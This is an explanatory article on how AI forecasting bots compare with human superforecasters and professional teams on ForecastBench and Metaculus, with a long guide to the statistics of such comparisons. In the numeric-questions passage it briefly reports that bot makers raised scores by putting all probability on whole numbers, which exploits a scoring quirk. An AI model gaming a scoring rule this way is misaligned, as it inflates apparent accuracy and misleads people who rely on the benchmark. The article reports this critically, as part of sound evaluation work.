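In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions that forecasters answer with quantiles. The institute does not appear to have published any results by early December. On 19 November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. For evidence from ForecastBench, Alexander still cited the July announcement.

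A new round would test people and current AI systems on the same questions, so the comparison wouldn't need a chain of older models. It would be most useful if the institute also published the individual forecasts and collected a first set before the group stage. Researchers could then compare an AI with one superforecaster, with the median of independent forecasts and with the median after discussion. The institute will have to decide whether the superforecasters may use AI. If they may, the new median will measure people working with AI and won't be directly comparable with the one from 2024.

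## Teams of professionals against teams of bots on Metaculus

ForecastBench compares each AI system with the median of a human panel, which at least one reader thought unfair to the AI. Metaculus avoids that mismatch by combining forecasts on both sides. Since 2024 it has repeatedly matched a team of professional forecasters against a team of the best bots from an open tournament. It chooses the professionals for their record on the site and their ability to explain their reasoning clearly.

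Metaculus uses the same rules to combine each ten-member team's forecasts into one per question. It takes the median on yes-or-no questions, the normalized median on multiple-choice questions and the average of the members' distributions on numeric questions. Neither side gets a correction that the other lacks, unlike in the FiveThirtyNine test, and nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are due.

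In the spring 2026 season, the professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered separately in the last hour and a half of those three days, without seeing what the professionals had said. However, a single bot is often a small panel itself. Metaculus's own bots, for example, forecast each question five times and submit an aggregate.

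### Choosing the ten bots

Metaculus chooses the bot team using only questions that the professionals did not answer. In spring 2026, it ranked the 173 bots that entered by their points on 198 such questions, and the top ten formed the team. It then compared the team with the professionals on the 99 questions that both sides answered. Choosing the ten bots that did best on the professionals' questions would have made bots look better than they are, because with so many entrants, some would have done well by luck.

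In the spring, only six of the bot team's ten members were among the ten best bots on the 99 shared questions. The fourth-best bot on those questions, cassi, had not qualified for the team. If Metaculus had picked the team with hindsight, it would have replaced four members and probably improved the team's score.

The "ten best" are the bots with the highest total scores, not the highest averages. One bot's average would have put it in the top five of the full leaderboard, but it finished 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Ranking by totals keeps out bots that were lucky on a handful of questions, but it also leaves out some good ones that joined late or broke down.

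### The scores since 2024

Metaculus compares the teams with a head-to-head score. If a yes-or-no question resolves yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b/p),

where b is the bot team's probability and p is the professionals'. If it resolves no, 1 − b and 1 − p take their place. Suppose the bot team gives an event 70% and the professionals give it 80%. The bots score −13.4 if it happens and +40.5 if it doesn't.

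An average score of −20 means that the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, such as 65% when the professionals gave 80%. An average score of −1.25 is equivalent to the bot team giving 79% when the professionals gave 80%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
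| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significant (p = 0.935) |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The improvement of about one point since spring was far from significant (p = 0.784). Metaculus gave a one-sided p-value of 0.247 for the spring gap, which must be doubled to about 0.49 to compare it with the summer's two-sided 0.935.

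The 2024 scores aren't fully comparable with the later ones. Metaculus began forming the bot team from the top ten bots in Q1 2025. Its earlier method picked nine bots in Q3 2024 and, judging by Metaculus's account of the next season, just one in Q4. The 2024 seasons also had only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus notes that the professionals' lead is usually larger on the numeric and multiple-choice questions it added in 2025, which may explain part of the drop in scores that year.

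But the mix of questions explains very little of the recovery in 2026. In Metaculus's analysis of Q2 2025, the bot team scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numeric questions and −32.9 on multiple-choice questions. With the spring 2026 mix of questions, those scores would average −18.7 instead of −20.03. On yes-or-no questions alone, the bot team improved from −14.8 to −2.5.

The series has no score for the second half of 2025, so it can't show whether the gap closed gradually or suddenly. The spring 2026 interval is less than half as wide as the Q2 2025 interval, although the number of questions was almost the same. The two teams' forecasts had therefore come much closer on individual questions as well as on average.

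Both teams change from season to season. Metaculus kept entering a bot based on GPT-4o, and the bot's rank fell from 4th of 55 in Q3 2024 to 82nd of 96 in Q2 2025. Other bots were clearly improving, but the gap between the bot team and the professionals did not shrink that year. Metaculus suggests that the professionals had learned to work as a team. They also had better AI tools for research, although the professionals Metaculus asked thought the teamwork had helped more.

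ForecastBench's human forecasts date from 2024, while the Metaculus comparison uses new forecasts from professionals, which makes it more direct. But the new forecasts measure what people can do with current AI tools, so they don't measure how well people would do without those tools.

### One season, several verdicts

The spring 2026 results are unusually detailed, and the verdict depends on which of them one quotes.

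| Comparison on the shared questions | Result | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bot team and professional team, average score | −1.25 | Statistically indistinguishable |
| The same teams, questions won | Professionals won 64% | Professionals |
| The same teams, numeric questions only | +3.47 | Bots |
| Best single bot and professional team | −4.51 | Professionals |
| Individuals, by total points | Nine of ten professionals beat every bot | Professionals |
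| Individuals, by average points | At most four of ten professionals beat every bot | Mixed |

The professionals won 64% of the questions but were barely ahead on points, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the professionals' 63 wins had averaged 10 points, the bots' 36 wins would have averaged about 14.

Confident forecasts can produce this pattern. Suppose the professionals say 95% and the bots say 90%. If the event happens, the professionals win by 5.4 points, and if it doesn't, the bots win by 69.3. The professionals would have to win about 93% of such questions to break even. The share of questions won is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, and so, for the same reason, is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%.

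The bots' lead on numeric questions is based on only 27 of them, and some features of the site favor bots in this format. Its software rejects numeric forecasts that fall almost entirely outside the allowed range, so the worst ones never count. Some bot makers also found they could raise their scores on questions about counts, such as aircraft deliveries, by putting all the probability on whole numbers. People would have to build such a forecast by hand. Metaculus converts these questions to another format when it notices the problem.

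### Why individual professionals led while the teams were level

The teams nearly tied because combining forecasts helped the bots more than it helped the professionals. In the individual ranking, nine professionals finished above all 173 bots, and the tenth finished below only two.

Metaculus ranks individuals by peer scores, which measure how much better a forecaster did than the other entrants. The ten professionals averaged about 22.6 points per question, and the six members of the bot team in the published top 20 averaged about 18.0. The best single bot averaged 20.5 and trailed the professional team by 4.5, so that team's score would be roughly 25 on the same scale. The bot team trailed the professional team by 1.25, so its score would be almost 24.

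These estimates are rough because some bots missed questions, but they suggest that the professional team did about 2.4 points better than its average member, while the bot team did nearly 6 points better than those six members. The median of ten bots would also have outscored most individual professionals, though almost no single bot could.

The likely reason is that the professionals had already read each other's forecasts. Each forecast reflected some of what the others knew, so taking the median added less. Their nine places in the top ten are also not independent evidence, since a good argument by one of them could have raised all their scores.

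Metaculus ranks individuals by total points, which penalizes bots that missed questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, a higher average than six of the ten professionals had, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and ranked 15th.

In summer 2026 the teams were again almost level. According to Wilson, only four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, compared with nine in spring. The individual results seem to have changed a lot since then, with almost no change in the team result.

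A small change in the best bot's score can change how many professionals finished ahead of every bot, because the professionals' scores were close together. The top bot in spring, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5 points, with a 95% interval from 14.4 to 26.5. If it had scored four points more on each question it answered, only four professionals would have finished ahead of every bot, the same number as in summer. Even with no change in the other 172 bots, that would have been enough to change the count, but it would have moved the median of ten bots very little.

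The count is still some evidence of which side forecasts better. In Q2 2025, all ten professionals beat every bot. In the 2024 seasons, Metaculus instead compared single bots with the professionals' median, which is a harder test for a bot. That median beat all 34 bots that answered enough questions in Q3, according to Metaculus, and all 32 in Q4.

### Adding weaker bots

In spring, Metaculus also tested bot teams of various sizes, from one bot to all 173, adding bots in order of their rank on the separate questions. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten all scored around −2, too close to tell apart. Scores got worse beyond ten bots and levelled off at about fifty.

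The summer season had 274 bots. Wilson reports that a team of the ten best scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 80%, the first score corresponds to a bot team that gave it almost 80%, and the second to one that gave it 71%. Both scores describe "the bots" in the same season, and Metaculus would have aggregated both teams' forecasts by the same rules.

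A median protects against this only when the bad forecasts are in the minority or scattered on both sides of the good ones. Suppose 274 bots forecast an event that then happens. The ten best bots give it a probability of 85%, another 50 give it 75%, and the other 214 give it 60%. The median is 60%, and it would still be 60% if the ten best had all given 99%. The mean is 64%, which is a little better because the good bots' forecasts raise it.

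A large panel can be accurate even when its members are weak forecasters. In the earlier example, each member was wrong on a random third of the questions, but the median of 101 people was almost perfect because on nearly every question at least half of them were right. When most members make the same mistake, though, adding more makes the median more reliably wrong. Suppose each bot has only a 40% chance of being on the right side of a hard question. A majority of three bots is then right 35% of the time, a majority of 11 bots 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 bots about 2% of the time.

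Bots are likely to make the same mistakes. More than 60 of the 173 bots in spring were Metaculus's own, which shared a single prompt and mostly used the same news search. Many of the others relied on the same few language models.

In an early season, Q3 2024, Metaculus asked some sets of questions in which the probabilities of two events should add up to the probability of a third. The professionals' medians for the two events added up to 1.02 times their median for the third. For the bot team the ratio was 1.24, so if its median for the third event was 50%, its medians for the other two added up to 62%. Most individual bots were considerably less consistent than this. Taking the median removed some of the inconsistency, but much of it remained because the bots erred in the same direction.

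Choosing the best members has worked differently for people than for bots, since the Metaculus users with the best reputations never clearly beat the full crowd. Volunteers probably read more varied news than bots and make more varied mistakes, so a panel of bots must be selected more strictly than a panel of people.

Ranking bots by their overall score may not be the best way to choose a team, either. Metaculus suggests looking for strong bots that complement each other, since a bot that is excellent on one subject may rank too low overall to make the team. The highest-ranked open-source bot in spring used this idea internally. It took the median of several models' forecasts and included xAI's Grok because Grok's errors were less correlated with those of the other models.

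### The Metaculus Cup

The result that received the most attention in 2026 came from the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, including bots, and ranks entrants individually rather than in teams. According to Astral Codex Ten, it has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system from Preseen came third.

AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup. AFP reported in "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" (October 2026) that no AI had won before. The standings were still changing late in the season. On 20 August, the leaderboard de Neufville published had the bot laertes first with 661 points, two people next with 621 and 588, and then the bots cassi and manticAI with 557 and 533.

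Margins like these can depend on very few questions. The person in second place was 64 points ahead of cassi. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a forecaster gains about that much over another on a single question by forecasting 95% instead of 50% the whole time it is open, if the event happens. The winner of the Cup is likely to be both skilled and lucky. In the spring bot tournament, laertes had qualified for the bot team but did not finish among the top 20 individuals on the 99 shared questions.

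De Neufville called such tournament successes "exhibition results" and did not think they proved that AI systems were equal to human forecasters. Alexander's more confident verdict in November rested partly on the Cup, which is good evidence that the best AI entrants can finish ahead of everyone in a strong open field. It is weaker evidence about how bots compare with professionals working together, whose team was level with the ten best bots that same summer.

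A rank in the Cup also depends on which entrants are counted. Metaculus's *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* cautions that a bot that placed 25th in a contest with 617 people did not necessarily outperform 95% of them. Many entrants answer only a few questions and so can't collect many points. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd in a field of 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%. Only 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among those, which is below the middle.

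The Community Prediction would be the natural panel benchmark for the two winners. Metaculus scores it in the Cup because the community competes against a guest forecaster, who in the summer season was the journalist Dylan Matthews. But neither de Neufville's August standings nor Alexander's article includes the community's score, so these reports of the AI victory compare the winners only with individuals.

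The Community Prediction has ranked in the top ten of the site's global leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016, so a few individuals beat it even over long periods, and more will do so over fifty questions. The two AI systems that finished above everyone else that summer probably beat it as well, but a single Cup isn't enough to show that they would do so regularly.

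## Testing whether an AI and a panel really differ in accuracy

Over a few dozen questions, an AI or a panel can score better than the other by luck. Before calling one more accurate, a researcher has to estimate how big a gap luck alone could produce.

### Score both on the same questions

The standard method is a paired test, which uses only the questions that both sides answered. The researcher subtracts the panel's score from the AI's on each question and tests the differences. Metaculus has compared bots with professionals this way since 2024, partly because the method is fair to a strong bot that joins a tournament late.

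In this invented example, a negative difference means that the AI was more accurate:

| Question | AI | Panel median | AI's Brier score | Panel's Brier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (happened) | 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| 2 (did not happen) | 20% | 30% | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| 3 (happened) | 30% | 20% | 0.49 | 0.64 | −0.15 |
| 4 (did not happen) | 10% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
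| 5 (happened) | 60% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| 6 (did not happen) | 60% | 70% | 0.36 | 0.49 | −0.13 |
| Average | | | 0.178 | 0.253 | −0.075 |

A t-test gives the 95% interval for the true difference as

average difference ± t × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of questions, and t is about 2 for large samples and 2.57 for six questions. Here s is 0.059, so the interval runs from −0.136 to −0.014. It excludes zero, which suggests that the AI is better.

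A researcher who compared the two columns of scores as separate samples would get an interval from about −0.38 to 0.23, which includes zero and so doesn't establish a difference in accuracy. Both columns vary a lot because questions 3 and 6 were hard for both sides and question 4 was easy for both. Subtracting one side's score from the other's on each question removes most of that variation. Without pairing, the researcher would need about 32 times as many questions for an equally precise estimate.

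Questions that close early can bias the comparison even when both sides answered them. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen within ten years, and each event has a 20% chance. After a year, about two of the events have happened, and only those questions have resolved. A forecaster who said 50% to everything scores 0.25 on them, while one who correctly said 20% scores 0.64. Once all 100 have resolved, the second forecaster has the better score, 0.16 compared with 0.25. Metaculus therefore left questions that closed early out of its analysis until their scheduled date.

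### A t-test or a bootstrap

The t-test assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, but forecasting scores often don't, because an occasional confident mistake produces a very bad score. The bootstrap avoids this assumption. It works as it does for a median, except that the computer resamples the questions and averages their differences.

Metaculus expected the bootstrap to be more cautious than the t-test, but its intervals were narrower. For one bot, the t-test's interval ran from −14 to 28 points and the bootstrap's from −8 to 20. The bootstrap is useless with very few questions. If a bot has five scores and all are positive, every resample is positive too, so the bootstrap would put the probability of a win at 100%. For a bot with the equivalent of only five questions, the bootstrap's interval was −4 to 10 and the t-test's was −115 to 130. Metaculus chose the t-test as its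 standard method.

### The panel is a sample too

Both methods treat the panel as fixed. They estimate how the result would change with other questions, but not with other panelists, and a different eight people would have produced different medians. In Han and Budescu's data, medians differed a lot between groups of the accounting students.

Whether the usual interval accounts for the chance of drawing an unusually good or bad panel depends on how forecasters are assigned to questions. If a new random group answers each question, differences in skill between groups add to the variation between questions, which the test already measures. If the same eight people answer every question and happen to be unusually good, they improve the panel's scores throughout, and this can't be detected from the score differences.

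The remedy is to resample forecasters as well as questions. In each round, the computer draws eight people from the panel with repeats, recomputes the median on every question, draws a set of questions, and averages the differences. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, and that replacing the panel would typically move its average Brier score by 0.008. The 95% intervals would then have these widths:

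| Questions | Resampling questions only | Resampling questions and forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.039 | ±0.042 |
| 400 | ±0.020 | ±0.025 |
| 1,600 | ±0.010 | ±0.018 |
| 6,400 | ±0.005 | ±0.016 |

With 100 questions, the choice of panelists adds little to the uncertainty. With 1,600, an AI that leads by 0.015 is significantly better than these eight people but not significantly better than panels of this kind in general. Adding questions cannot bring the interval below about ±0.016, so narrowing it further requires a larger panel.

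Resampling a panel of eight with replacement gives only about five different people on average. The resampled medians therefore tend to score worse than the real panel's median, which makes the AI look better by comparison. It is safer to use the resampling only to estimate the spread and to centre the interval on the observed difference.

This method would be awkward to apply to ForecastBench's superforecasters, because some questions had answers from only three of them. Redrawing the 39 people with repeats would leave such a question with no answers about 4% of the time. The superforecasters had also read each other's reasoning, so redrawing individuals understates how much a separate group, with its own discussion, might have differed.

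Resampling people is unnecessary if the claim is only about the participants. Metaculus calculated its spring 2026 interval from the variation between questions, so it applies to the ten professionals who took part, not to professional forecasters in general.

### How many questions a test needs

The spring result can also help estimate how many questions a close contest needs. The bot team trailed by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Half the interval's width is 3.62 points, or 1.98 standard errors, so one standard error is about 1.82 points. Multiplying that by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points per question.

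To detect a true gap g, a researcher needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s/g)²

questions. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

| True gap (points per question) | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 26 |
| 5 | about 100 |
| 2.5 | about 410 |
| 1.25 | about 1,650 |
| 0.26 | about 38,000 |

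If the professionals really were 1.25 points better, a season of 99 questions had only about a 10% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting 1,650 questions would take 17 seasons, which is more than five years at three seasons a year, and both teams would have changed by the end. The last row shows the gap Wilson reported for summer 2026, which is too small for any realistic tournament to distinguish from zero.

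The standard deviation can change as much as the gap does. The interval for Q2 2025 implies that it fell to about 42 points per question, because the two teams' forecasts had become more alike. At that level, a gap of 1.25 would need almost 9,000 questions. Someone planning a comparison should therefore take the standard deviation from a recent trial and set g to the smallest gap that would matter to the forecasts' users. An observed gap is a poor choice for g because it is partly luck.

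### "No significant difference" is not "equal"

A test with few questions will rarely find a significant difference, even when one exists. Metaculus warned that its spring result should not be confused with a tie. Karger and colleagues noted that the small number of questions in Schoenegger and colleagues' study limited its statistical power.

An equivalence test is designed to support a claim of equality. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would still count as equal in practice. The test then has to rule out a gap larger than the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus and plus the margin.

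The 90% interval for spring 2026 runs from about −4.3 to 1.8, so the two teams were equivalent within 5 points but were not shown to be equivalent within 3. Five points is the difference between giving the actual outcome 80% and giving it 76%. A buyer who only wants to know that the bots aren't much worse can use just the lower end and conclude that they trail by no more than about 4.3 points.

Even if two teams were exactly equal in accuracy, it would also take about 700 questions to show with 80% power that they differ by less than 2 points, assuming the spring's standard deviation.

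The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, which is easy to set too wide, as Schoenegger and colleagues did with 0.081. The 0.025 gap between the superforecaster median and the public median on ForecastBench in 2024 is a natural upper limit, because a margin near that size would treat ordinary survey respondents as equivalent to superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute gave no margin when it announced parity in July 2026.

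### Questions that resolve together

All these calculations assume that each question is separate evidence. Metaculus once asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a new strain of mpox. Many of the answers would be yes if the virus spread widely, and most would be no if it didn't, so a forecaster who judged the spread correctly would get credit many times for one good judgment.

Metaculus's solution is to give related questions less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, each gets a weight of

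log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1).

When Metaculus repeats a question, the second version counts for 1/2, the third for 1/3, and so on. The t-test then uses the total weight as the number of questions, which widens the interval. Metaculus admits that the choice of weights is partly subjective.

A standard formula gives another estimate of what a group is worth. If the score differences on any two of its questions have a correlation of r, the N questions carry as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. Here are both estimates, with r = 0.5:

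| Questions in the group | Weight of each (Metaculus) | Total weight | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 1.71 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 1.97 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a group of questions never provides more information than two independent questions. The Metaculus weights may therefore give too much weight to large groups of closely linked questions, though they are far better than counting 64 linked questions as 64 independent ones.

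Weighting can change a ranking considerably. In the 2024 tournament, one Metaculus bot did very badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms. Counting those three as 1.5 questions helped move it from 13th place to 6th, while another bot fell from 18th to 36th.

ForecastBench has the same problem, because it asks for forecasts of each dataset question at up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The 422 dataset forecasts in the 2024 human comparison came from about 110 questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, describes a test of 1,610 questions, made by asking 322 market questions at five dates each. Under Metaculus's rule for repeats, these would count as about 735, so an interval that treated all 1,610 as independent would need to be almost 1.5 times as wide. A researcher who would rather not choose weights can bootstrap whole groups,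 so that each resample includes either all five versions of a question or none of them.

Grouping doesn't help when one hidden event affects nearly every question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of questions about US politics in 2025, many of which depended on who won the 2024 election. It also describes a simplified version, in which a hidden fair coin decides whether a long series of flips comes up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets an average logarithmic score of 0.69, where lower is better. A gambler who always says 67% gets 0.64 if the hidden coin favors heads and 0.87 if it doesn't.

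The gambler is worse on average, at 0.75, but finishes ahead of the honest forecaster half the time, and adding more flips makes this more certain. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing in several periods, with different forecast dates as well as different resolution dates, so that one election doesn't decide the result in every period.

### Testing hundreds of entrants

If 274 bots, the number that entered in summer 2026, were all exactly as accurate as a human benchmark, about seven would still beat it by a statistically significant margin in a test that gives each a 2.5% chance of doing so by luck.

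One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 274 bots a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00018. This makes even one false winner unlikely, but it also misses many real ones. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false winners among those declared. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. It accepts every entrant up to the last one that passes, even if earlier ones failed.

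In Dominus' 527 tests against the market price, the smallest p-value for beating the market was 0.004, about 40 times the first threshold of 0.000095. Dominus could not apply the Bonferroni correction because a bootstrap of 2,000 resamples cannot produce a p-value below 0.0005. Running hundreds of bootstrap tests requires many more resamples.

Metaculus avoids the problem by making one main comparison, between the professionals and a team of bots that it selects using other questions. This is wise because a bot's rank can depend heavily on which questions are counted. In Metaculus's early results, one bot ranked first in the comparison with the professionals but 40th among the bots, partly because it had given 1% to an event that happened. The professionals hadn't answered that question, so it didn't count in the comparison with them.

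Correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove the effect of luck on the panel's score. If every AI is compared with the same human forecasts, a panel that happened to score 0.01 worse than it normally would gives every AI a 0.01 advantage, and dozens may beat it together. Their wins would look like independent confirmations, but they would all depend on the same luck.

### Rerun the comparison with other benchmarks

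The researcher should choose one aggregate in advance for the main result and then repeat the comparison with others. *AIA Forecaster* makes part of this check possible, because it gives both the median and the mean of the two ForecastBench panels. The team behind it ran its system after the events had happened, but tried to keep later information out of the system's searches. The system scored 0.1076:

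| Human benchmark | Brier score | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.1110 | 0.0034 |
| Superforecaster mean | 0.1123 | 0.0047 |
| Public median | 0.1450 | 0.0374 |
| Public mean | 0.1586 | 0.0510 |

The AI is ahead in every row, although *AIA Forecaster* describes the AI's lead over the superforecasters as statistically indistinguishable from zero. The choice of aggregate changes the public's score ten times as much as the superforecasters' score. An AI that scored 0.150 would do worse than the public median but better than the public mean, so reporting only one of those results would be misleading.

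A full check would also compare the AI with the geometric mean of the panel's odds, after moving forecasts of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, and with the medians of smaller panels. The researcher can draw many random groups of, say, three, five and seven people without repeats and record how often the AI beats the median for each group size. Beating nearly all groups of three but only half the groups of seven, for example, would be more informative than a single win or loss.

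The AI's side needs the same care. Metaculus tested bot teams of many sizes and got the best result from a team of four, but still reported the ten-bot team it had chosen beforehand as its main result. It also ranked the bots without question weights, and the top ten were the same.

The choice of scoring rule can also change which forecaster ranks higher. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 50 toss-up questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but gives every toss-up 50% has a Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. One who gives every rare event 5% but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the toss-ups scores 0.099. A client who worries about disasters would prefer the first forecaster, despite the worse score. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration,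 meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

If reasonable versions of the comparison lead to different conclusions, the researcher should say so and report all the scores. Choosing the most favorable version afterwards is another form of the many-entrants problem.

### A checklist for published claims

- Did the AI and the people answer the same questions, from the same date, before anyone knew the outcomes?
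- Which human benchmark did the AI beat, and how many people answered each question?
- Did the researchers fix the aggregate, the adjustments and the choice of AI system in advance?
- How many separate events do the questions cover, once repeats and related questions count as one group?
- What is the interval for the difference itself? Two overlapping intervals, one for each side, are no substitute.
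- Does that interval allow for a different panel, or only for different questions?
- If the claim is "parity", how large a gap could the test have missed, and what margin did the researchers set?
- How many other systems did they test against the same benchmark?
- Does the AI still win if the panel median becomes a mean, or the mean a median?
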